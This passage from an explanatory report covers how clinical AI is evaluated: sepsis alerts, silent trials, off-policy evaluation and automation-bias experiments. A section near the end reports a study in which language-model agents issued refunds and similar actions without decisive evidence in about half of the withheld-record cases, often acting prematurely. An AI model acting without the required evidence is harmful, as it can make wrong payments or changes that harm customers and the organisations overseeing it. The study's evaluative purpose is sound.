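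Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different kind of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

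The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases. This required a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. The proportion of flagged visits that involved sepsis (the positive predictive value) ranged from 13% to 26%. It was lowest at Michigan and 20% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, even though sepsis was more than twice as common among the visits analysed at Michigan. Michigan's lower specificity, 83% compared with 96% at MetroHealth, outweighed this difference. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's flagged visits would have involved sepsis.

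The 60% figure leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour of a visit. The researchers excluded them because the model's scores are unreliable during that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan this removed 30% of cases, so the alert gave a usable warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Staff were already receiving the new version's alerts during the study, which could have made the alerts look more accurate than they were. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if a doctor ordered a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsened around the same time. If an alert led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys were failing for some other reason, the patient would meet the definition and the alert would count as correct. In the earlier feedback examples, by contrast,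 successful treatment made a good alert look wrong. The old version was running silently, so its alerts could not influence what doctors ordered, and the comparison may therefore favour the new version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Their definition of sepsis leaves out patients who had it but were never treated, and an alert should help those patients most.

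### A recommender tested on stored records

The AI Clinician is the standard example of a recommender judged by off-policy evaluation. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). They used reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward, in this case survival. Every four hours, the software recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, such as norepinephrine.

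The researchers trained the AI Clinician on one American database of intensive care patients and tested it on another. Using off-policy evaluation, they estimated that the software would do better than the doctors. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the software would have recommended.

A useless recommender could also produce the second result, so the result doesn't show that doctors should follow the software. In a hypothetical example, a recommender always recommends no vasopressor. Out of 1,000 patients, 800 are stable, receive no vasopressor and have a 5% mortality rate. The other 200 are in shock, receive the drug and have a 40% mortality rate. Mortality is much lower among patients whose treatment matched the recommendation, yet following it for everyone would be disastrous. The AI Clinician took much more of each patient's condition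 into account, but the same bias could remain on a smaller scale if doctors noticed signs of severity that the records omit.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) ask whether the software in such studies had access to everything that influenced the doctors' choices, and whether it would behave as intended with new patients. They also ask how much of the data is relevant to the new policy, since few patients will have received the dose it recommends at every step.

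Some of the AI Clinician's developers later studied its safety. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four dangerous clinical situations and checked how often the software and the doctors made a hazardous choice in each. The software made hazardous choices less often than the doctors in three of the four. The team then changed the software's reward function to discourage such choices and retrained it. This is useful evidence that the software avoids some known mistakes. It doesn't resolve the objection about unrecorded severity, and avoiding four kinds of mistake is a much lower standard than choosing the best dose.

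Research after the original model has faced the same difficulty. The policy mentioned earlier with an effective sample size of one patient out of 500 comes from a 2026 paper, also on sepsis treatment. Similarly, De Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, report that most of the evidence on software that learns to adjust ventilators still comes from retrospective data and offline evaluation.

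#### How much research stops here

*Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 systematic reviews of AI for intensive care. It rated 29 of them (85%) at the lowest level of implementation, offline research prototypes. Two reviews contained signs of technical integration with hospital systems, and three contained signs of supervised use as decision support. None contained evidence of the highest level, routine use as an established part of care.

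Nine of the reviews included some prospective evaluation or assessment of impact, so a few systems had been tested on new patients, but they were not much closer to use in patient care. Of the eight reviews on treatment support, which are the most relevant to recommendations, only one reported calibration.

These figures count reviews rather than systems, and the reviews often cite the same studies. They also lag behind practice. The second version of Epic's model was in use at 731 hospitals several months before Żerdziński and colleagues did their search, although it covers whole hospitals rather than intensive care alone. The overview therefore doesn't show how many hospitals use AI, but it suggests that those using it in intensive care have little published evidence from real use to go on.

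### Silent trials

Unlike the four health systems that already relied on sepsis alerts, the Massachusetts hospital group Mass General Brigham could test the second version of Epic's model before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report the trial, which went roughly as follows:

1. The team matched each of the model's inputs to the corresponding item in the local records, and trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits.
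2. They froze it. The version, training settings and calibration stayed the same throughout the trial.
3. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. The record system stored the scores but didn't show them to clinicians.
4. Researchers later worked out from the records who had sepsis and when it began. They checked their database queries against 35 patient records.
5. They compared the scores with the outcomes and looked for any change in accuracy from week to week.

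A silent trial runs the software on live data, which catches problems that stored records can hide. For example, a nurse might take a blood sample at 2:00 and the laboratory might report the result at 3:10. If the database files the result under 2:00, a test on stored records can give the software the result more than an hour early. In a silent trial, the software doesn't get the result until the laboratory reports it. The trial also avoids the feedback problem, because nobody sees the scores and so they can't change the treatment.

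The trial covered 198,494 visits to nine hospitals between March and August 2024. Sepsis has no single definitive test, so Dutta and colleagues judged the same scores against three established definitions. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. The AUC was highest under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting. But the share of correct alerts was highest under Sepsis-3, the research definition on which the team had trained the model, partly because it counted more than twice as many patients as having sepsis. A hospital could get a better or worse result by changing the definition and leaving the software the same.

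Under Sepsis-3, a threshold score of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity. It caught 82.4% of cases and falsely flagged 19.3% of the other visits. The median lead time was 3.4 hours before sepsis onset, which the team dated from the first culture or antibiotics. Averaged over the 168-day trial, the threshold flagged about 250 visits a day across the nine hospitals, and about 29 of those involved sepsis. Managers can use these figures to estimate how many nurses they need to check the alerts.

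#### Counting patients or counting alerts

Another silent trial shows that a model's measured performance can depend heavily on what researchers count as one prediction. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the general version of the same model on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted each stay once, but 0.62 when they checked throughout the stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

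The usual method takes the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient never developed it. This ignores many false alarms. If a patient without sepsis stays for five days and 30 of their 480 scores are above the threshold, the method counts one error. If another patient triggers false alerts on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the method ignores Monday's alerts. It also selects scores using the time of onset, which doctors don't know in advance. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, notes that researchers typically score retrospective tests once per visit, so the problem probably affects many published results.

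Tuttle and colleagues found about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, but 24 when they counted predictions, a considerable difference for staff.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden of alerts, but note that it can't make them more accurate. In the Tufts data, muting for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53, close to chance, because patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alerts that caused the later, important ones to be muted. This result may understate the value of muting, because a silent trial can't show whether a nurse who checked a patient after the first alert would watch him more closely for the rest of the shift.

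The table below gives the main results for the two versions. The figures count each visit once and use the Sepsis-3 definition, except in the first row.

| Version and place | How it ran | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Scores compared with stored records | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–25 | Silently, alongside version 2 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
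| Version 2, same four systems | With live alerts | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham, 2024 | Silently, after local training | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Version 2, Tufts, 2024 | Silently, without local training | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The last two rows don't isolate the effect of local training, because the hospitals and thresholds also differed. Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 when they scored individual predictions over eight hours, compared with 0.62 at Tufts, but their method was slightly different.

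#### What stays hidden in a silent trial

In a silent trial, clinicians don't see the alerts, so their responses can't affect the data. But the trial also can't measure whether they would dismiss alerts, act on them quickly or grow tired of false alarms. The Mass General Brigham trial recorded 29 true alerts a day, but it couldn't show how many of those patients would have received antibiotics sooner, or how many of the others would have received them needlessly.

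A silent trial of a recommender can compare the dose it suggests with the dose the nurse gave. If the software suggests 6 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute and the nurse gives 4, researchers can see the disagreement and ask experts to review it, but they can't see how the patient would have responded to 6. A silent trial of a system that would make the decision itself has the same limit, but it can still show how often the system would have ordered something plainly dangerous and how often it would have handed the case back to a person.

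At the actuation stage, the software can calculate pump commands without sending them. This may reveal missing readings or absurd commands. But the patient's blood pressure still responds to the nurse's doses, so an oscillation like the one in the delayed-reading example would never develop.

### Studies of systems in use

Researchers have to show people the output to learn how they respond. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) did this with TREWS, the warning system mentioned earlier, in one of the best-known studies of a sepsis alert in use, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*. They monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a doctor or other provider within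 three hours had a 3.3 percentage point lower risk of dying in hospital than those whose alert was not, after adjustment for differences between the patients.

Everyone in this comparison received an alert, so it measures the benefit of responding promptly, not the benefit of having the system. The main difficulty is that providers choose which alerts to confirm.

Suppose that 500 flagged patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death. Another 500 have a 25% risk and several illnesses that make the diagnosis unclear. Doctors respond promptly to 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the unclear ones, and we assume that speed does not affect survival. Of the 600 patients with a prompt response, 90 die, or 15%. Of the other 400, 85 die, or about 21%. The prompt response appears to reduce mortality by 6 percentage points even though it had no effect. Adjustment can remove this difference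 if the records show which cases were obvious, but doctors judge that at the bedside and rarely write it down.

Responses to alerts are far from random in other areas of medicine too. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.8 million primary care alerts in New York, of which providers acted on 14.65%. Providers were less likely to act during follow-up and acute care visits, and slightly less likely as the working day went on. Their response also varied with the subject of the alert. Comparing the alerts they acted on with those they did not would therefore partly mean comparing different kinds of visit.

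#### Before and after

Comparing whole periods avoids this problem because it includes every patient, whether or not anyone responded. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) did this for COMPOSER, another sepsis model, using data on 6,217 patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2023. After the alerts began, hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The share of patients who received the full recommended set of early sepsis treatments and tests rose by 5 percentage points.

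The extra treatment alone is unlikely to explain a fall in mortality this large. It would have had to prevent 1.9 deaths for every 5 additional patients who received it, or a death in 38% of them, which is implausibly high. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the figure would be a more believable 6%. The alerts may also have led to faster treatment for patients who would have received the full set anyway, or something else may have improved at the same time.

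Much besides the system could have changed between the two periods. The earlier period included waves of covid-19, which affected both patients and staff. Modelling the earlier trend helps account for gradual changes, but not for a sudden change that coincided with the new system.

An alert can also change who counts as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases a month and 15 deaths. Alerts then lead doctors to find and treat 20 milder cases, one of them fatal. Mortality among patients with sepsis falls from 15% to 13.3%, a drop almost as large as the one in San Diego, although the alerts have saved nobody. Researchers can look for this by checking whether recorded cases have increased, as Wong, Currey and colleagues did, or by comparing deaths among all emergency department patients.

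#### Feeding newborns on the software's advice

A newer study looks at a system that goes further than an alert. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed loop construction of hypoglycemia risk management for high risk neonates*, describe software for newborns at risk of low blood sugar at a maternity hospital in Shaoxing, China. It uses fixed rules based on national expert guidance rather than machine learning. When a baby is born, it checks the records for risk factors such as diabetes in the mother, and tells the nurse to measure the baby's blood sugar within two hours. The next step depends on the result:

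- Below 2.2 millimoles per litre, it recommends a transfer to intensive care.
- Between 2.2 and 2.6, it recommends a transfer if the baby has symptoms. Otherwise it recommends extra feeding and another test 30 minutes later.
- Between 2.6 and 3.3, it schedules the next test in three hours.
- At 3.3 or above, it schedules the next test in six hours.

Nurses can follow the software's advice on feeding and testing without asking a doctor. For a transfer, which is more serious, a doctor has to examine the baby and enter an order. Every action requires a nurse or a doctor, although the researchers call the arrangement a closed loop.

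One study compared the same wards before and after the system arrived. Low blood sugar (any reading below 2.2 mmol/L) occurred in 62 of 522 high-risk babies (11.9%) in January to March 2024 and in 24 of 417 (5.8%) in April to June. During the second period, the rate was 5.4% in wards with the system and 9.3% in wards without it.

If the wards in the second comparison were otherwise alike, the rate would have fallen from 11.9% to about 9.3% even without the system, so over 40% of the apparent improvement in the first comparison came from something else. But the wards may have differed in other ways. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference between wards runs from about 0.1 to 7.6 percentage points, and it treats the babies as independent even though each group shared the same few wards and nurses.

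It is also unclear how the system could have produced the improvement. Of the 6,667 babies it managed up to the end of 2025, 410 had low blood sugar at the first test. These were nearly all the cases, since the rate was 0.4% or less at each later test, partly because babies with a low first result went to intensive care and left the study. According to the testing protocol, nurses took the first reading before the first feed. Advice the software gives after a reading can't have prevented that reading from being low.

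The early warning may have changed how nurses cared for the babies before the test, or when they did the test. Blood sugar shifts quickly in the first hours of life, so testing earlier or later could change the number of low readings even if the babies were equally healthy. Chen and colleagues could check this by comparing the time of the first test in the two groups of wards.

Either way, the results reflect the alert at birth more than the feeding advice. They also don't show whether nurses can safely act on that advice without a doctor, because nurses at the hospital were already responsible for early feeding before it had the software. Testing this would require comparing wards that use the same software but differ in whether nurses need a doctor's approval before acting on its feeding advice. The study would also have to measure how babies fared after the first low reading, such as how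 long their blood sugar stayed low and how many needed intensive care.

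## Controlled experiments with human operators and AI agents

In the newborn study, the wards with and without the software may have differed in other ways, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of the software's advice. A controlled experiment keeps the task the same and changes one thing at a time. Researchers can vary how much of the work the software does, whether its advice is right, or what evidence is available before someone acts. Most of these experiments use simulated cases, so researchers can supply wrong advice without harming a patient.

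### More automation, and what happens when it fails

Human-factors researchers call one of the main findings in this area the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a trade-off in which more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but people do worse when it fails than they would have with less automation.

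The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by some of the same researchers. It combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of one function in the 2000 model, or also took on a later one. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, which shows how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if a measure always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and around 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

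| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing the current state of the system) | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistent the direction of an effect is, not its size, so a tau of −0.34 doesn't mean that operators did 34% worse.

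The trade-off looked sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, which is roughly the step from an alert to a recommendation. In the six experiments that included this step, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The second average is weaker evidence than it seems, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both.

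The proposed explanation is still plausible. A nurse who chooses each dose of norepinephrine herself has to keep track of how the patient responded to the last one. If she has spent the night approving the software's doses, she may know much less about the patient when the software stops.

#### Do professionals show the same effect?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They find little sign of the trade-off in these four, but only one, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a breakdown. It found no effect, which is weak evidence that the trade-off doesn't affect professionals.

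The same two researchers later reported a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear power crews carried out procedures in a full simulator of their control room, with different levels of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures about equally well at each level.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this study, software that guided crews through test procedures, never failed. The failure was in a plant valve. The equivalent in intensive care would be a patient who starts bleeding while the pump controller works normally, rather than a controller that misreads the patient's blood pressure. Good automation could make the bleeding easier to handle but the misreading harder to handle.

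They also note that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. In its test of situation awareness, operators had to say which plant readings were important, but not what those readings currently were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex workplaces, and the evidence supports that. A hospital can't assume that trained nurses will escape the effect, or that it will be as strong for them as for students in a laboratory.

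#### Information or a recommendation

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding a recommendation to AI-provided information with 35 clinicians from six health care organisations. The clinicians had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked under three conditions: without AI support, with an AI summary of the patient's information, or with the summary and a recommendation. The researchers controlled the AI's output and deliberately included some wrong recommendations.

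Clinicians made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone produced no significant improvement, but the difference between the summary alone and the summary with the recommendation was not significant either. If accuracy were 60% with no support, 66% with the summary and 70% with both (invented figures), a small study might detect the 10-point gap and miss the two smaller ones. The experiment therefore supports giving clinicians both, but doesn't show how much the recommendation adds to the summary.

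The recommendation also came at the end of each case, when many of the clinicians had already decided. They could use it to check their decision, and it didn't slow them down. The result may not hold for software that shows its recommendation first.

Some systems give operators several possible actions instead of a single recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, GridOptions, which is in use in a power grid control room and presents evidence for and against each action. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the software, because operators have to compare options instead of accepting or rejecting one. But the paper is conceptual and gives no error rates for operators with or without the tool.

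### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to discount evidence against it. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, a nurse might raise a dose because the software suggested it, although the patient's blood pressure is already high. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from software.

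Errors of commission and omission need different tests. Researchers test for commission by giving people wrong recommendations, but to test for omission they need cases in which something goes wrong and the software does not flag it. An evaluation of the blood pressure alert that included only patients for whom it sounded would miss all errors of omission.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested for commission outside medicine by giving a target identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task earlier. The cadets were less prone to bias than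 the public, and their trust in algorithmic advice was better matched to its quality.

Military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. Only 45% of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful than their classmates. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

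Both groups had to give an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this requirement made people less likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. An evaluator should therefore show the advice at the same point in the task as the real system does. If the software will suggest a dose before the nurse has thought of one, a test in which she answers first could make her seem less reliant on the advice than she will be at work.

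#### Radiologists and a fictitious AI

An earlier experiment found strong automation bias in radiologists reading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment and calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

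| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it also includes the benefit of right advice. Suppose a very experienced radiologist would rate 70% of these mammograms correctly without help (an invented figure). Right advice would then raise accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and wrong advice would lower it by about 25. To separate the two effects, an experiment must also measure how people do on the same cases with no advice.

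*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations they were told came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. If a doctor can accept a recommended dose with one click but has to type a reason for rejecting it, a test on paper will probably underestimate how often she accepts bad doses.

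### Why the advice has to be wrong some of the time

Doctors who accept 98% of suggestions may be checking them carefully or approving them carelessly, and evaluators can only tell by seeing how the doctors respond to bad suggestions. Evaluators also need good suggestions to see whether people reject sound advice. An evaluation needs separate results for good and bad suggestions.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a radiography experiment in which participants, some of them students, interpreted each image on their own before seeing the AI's feedback, which consisted of a heatmap and a yes-or-no decision. Compared with their unaided baseline, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6.

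Across all images, the students improved by 4.4 points. This average depends on how often the AI was wrong, which was in about 38% of cases, judging from the figures. If the students responded in the same way to software that was right 95% of the time, they would gain about 11.9 points on average, but they would lose about 2.8 points if it was right only 30% of the time. An experimenter could therefore make the same software look helpful or harmful by changing the proportion of cases it gets wrong.

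The students' overall improvement came entirely from healthy images. On images that showed disease, their accuracy fell by 3.4 points after the AI feedback. In a clinic, that could mean fewer false alarms for healthy patients but more missed fractures or tumours.

Asking people how much they trust the advice does not replace this test. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study, the participants were mainly nurses. They trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The study contrasts this result with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement. Either the people or the task could explain the difference, because the dermatologists were specialists classifying skin images, while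 the nurses read short primary care cases.

Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) found that clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the software's accuracy. They also felt more confident with the software than without it. The paper calls this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual limit of 0.05.

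### The person and the software together

In the invented dosing example, doctors using the software did worse than the software alone. Similarly, two of the three groups of radiologists reading mammograms did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion from the fictitious AI. The AI was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. Weighting the two columns of the table in that proportion gives an accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced.

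About a fifth of the time, they gave a wrong rating even though the suggestion was right, and they followed most of the wrong suggestions.

Sometimes the software's accuracy also depends on the person using it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on who did the scan. A different angle or more pressure on the probe can change the image the software receives. A test on stored images, which someone has already selected for quality, would miss this variation.

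The operators' accuracy in recommending biopsies was 69.8% before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. With only five patients, the experiment is weak evidence of how the software would perform elsewhere. The average may have barely changed because hardly anyone changed their mind, or because the AI corrected some mistakes and caused about as many new ones. The review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, which would show which of these happened and whether the harmful changes are concentrated among less experienced staff.

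### How far these results carry over to work

Wrong advice is far more common in these experiments than in most working systems, because participants would have to review too many cases to encounter enough rare mistakes. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. If the software were wrong on 1% of mammograms, each radiologist would have to read about 1,200 to encounter 12 mistakes, and the 27 radiologists would have to read more than 32,000 in total.

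Frequent mistakes in an experiment may make people more suspicious of the software than they would be at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A nurse who has seen 500 good suggestions in a row may barely look at the next one. The mammogram experiment tried to build this kind of trust by starting with ten correct suggestions, but these are a poor substitute for months of use.

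Other features of experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. Participants have little reason to check advice carefully if nobody will suffer from a mistake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited participants through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence was much weaker in studies that gave experts a task from their own job, including all four that found no automation bias.

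These influences work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger for a particular system, so an error rate measured in an experiment is a poor prediction of the rate on a ward. Comparisons within one experiment, such as between two designs or between students and experts, should generalise better, although these too could change with practice. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show whether people learn to recognise the software's typical mistakes or gradually stop checking.

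A hospital could reduce some of these problems by testing staff repeatedly over several months, using the real screens and a few wrong suggestions hidden among many good ones. For safety, it would have to use simulated patients, so the stakes would still be artificial.

### When an agent acts without the evidence

Software agents are programs that use a language model and tools to carry out requests, such as refunding a payment or changing a record. If an agent works alone, no person checks whether its choices make sense, so it has to gather the necessary evidence itself and stop if that evidence is missing.

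*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by hiding evidence from agents. For example, if a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, the agent should establish before paying that the charge is a duplicate, that it is still eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. Looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't count as checking.

Lin and colleagues ran 43 simulated cases, each requiring a single action, on three configurations. Each configuration combined a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.8-Flash) with the program that connects it to its tools. The main test condition kept the same instructions and tools but made one decisive record unavailable. Two further conditions also withheld that record. In one, the agent received the relevant tool responses as a package. In the other, the requester said that someone had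 already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory.

| Condition | DeepSeek acted | GLM acted | Qwen acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence available | 41 of 42 | 36 of 43 | 42 of 43 |
| Decisive record withheld | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Withheld, with the tool responses in a package | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Withheld, with the requester's assurance | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

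(The counts in the first row follow from the changes that Lin and colleagues report between paired cases.)

Removing the record made all three configurations act less often, but they still acted in about half of the cases. In 65 of the 66 cases in which an agent acted without the record, it had used the tool that would normally supply it, so the problem wasn't simply a failure to look. This doesn't prove that the agent noticed the record was missing, since it may have used the tool to look up something else.

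For 22 of the cases, Lin and colleagues also prepared a version in which a record contradicted the action, for example by showing that a charge was not refundable. The contradictory record reduced the share of cases with an action by 55 to 70 percentage points, compared with 37 to 45 points when the record was missing. The two comparisons use different sets of cases, so the difference between them is uncertain.

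Surprisingly, assuring the agents that everything was in order made them much less likely to act (last row of the table). Perhaps they found the assurance suspicious, or perhaps it drew their attention to the missing record. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the assurance both mentioned the record and vouched for it. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect, with 20 or 21 actions in each configuration. Fewer actions don't always mean better judgement, since an agent can also stop because it produced an invalid answer.

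An evaluation that checks only the final result could miss the problem. If the hidden record would have shown that the refund was proper, the customer received the right amount and the database looks correct. But the agent was right only by luck, and the same behaviour could produce a wrong refund for the next customer.

#### Judging an action and carrying it out

Lin and colleagues also compared agents that judged a proposed action with agents that had to investigate and act. On the same single-action cases, three configurations judged at least 95% of proposed actions correctly but completed at most 52% of the tasks successfully. This looks like a serious warning against using tests of recommendations to approve automatic action.

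Part of the gap comes from stricter scoring, because an agent failed the second test if it missed any required piece of evidence, even if its action was right. In another comparison, the researchers scored only the decision on a balanced set of cases. Judging a proposed action was then easier by 5 to 22 points in seven of the eight configurations with enough data, and harder by 10 points in the eighth. The gap still matters, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

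The agents mostly went wrong by acting too early. In a larger test with ten configurations, between 37% and 67% of the agents' attempts at a single action came before they had all the required evidence. Once they had it, nine of the ten configurations succeeded at least 93% of the time. An evaluator would learn more about these agents by checking what evidence they had when they acted than by testing whether they can fill in a refund form correctly.

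Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the larger test but not in the withholding experiment. They also acted too early in 39% to 50% of their attempts in the larger test, so the problem is not limited to the models in the table. But the withholding experiment's sample is small. Each configuration attempted each case only once with the record withheld, and a result of 23 out of 43 is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 68%.

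The customers and payments were also fictional, and a decisive record was missing in every case of the main test condition. In a real refund department, it might be missing in 1% of requests. Out of 10,000 requests, an agent that acts in half of such cases would then make about 50 refunds without the evidence it needs. The cost depends on why the records are missing. Most of the 50 refunds will probably be correct if the database is occasionally slow, but most could be wrong if records tend to be missing for disputed or fraudulent charges.

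## Randomised trials in use, from alerts to closed-loop control

Randomised trials test whether real patients do better with the software, which experiments with invented cases can't show. Researchers randomly assign patients, or the doctors or wards that care for them, to have the software or go without it. These trials now cover all four stages, and their outcomes range from deaths in hospital to the minutes per day that a person's blood sugar stays within a safe range.

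### Three alerts from the same heart test

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through sensors on the skin. It is quick and cheap, so hospitals use it on many of the patients they admit. Software can check one recording for several problems, and the resulting alerts have had quite different effects.

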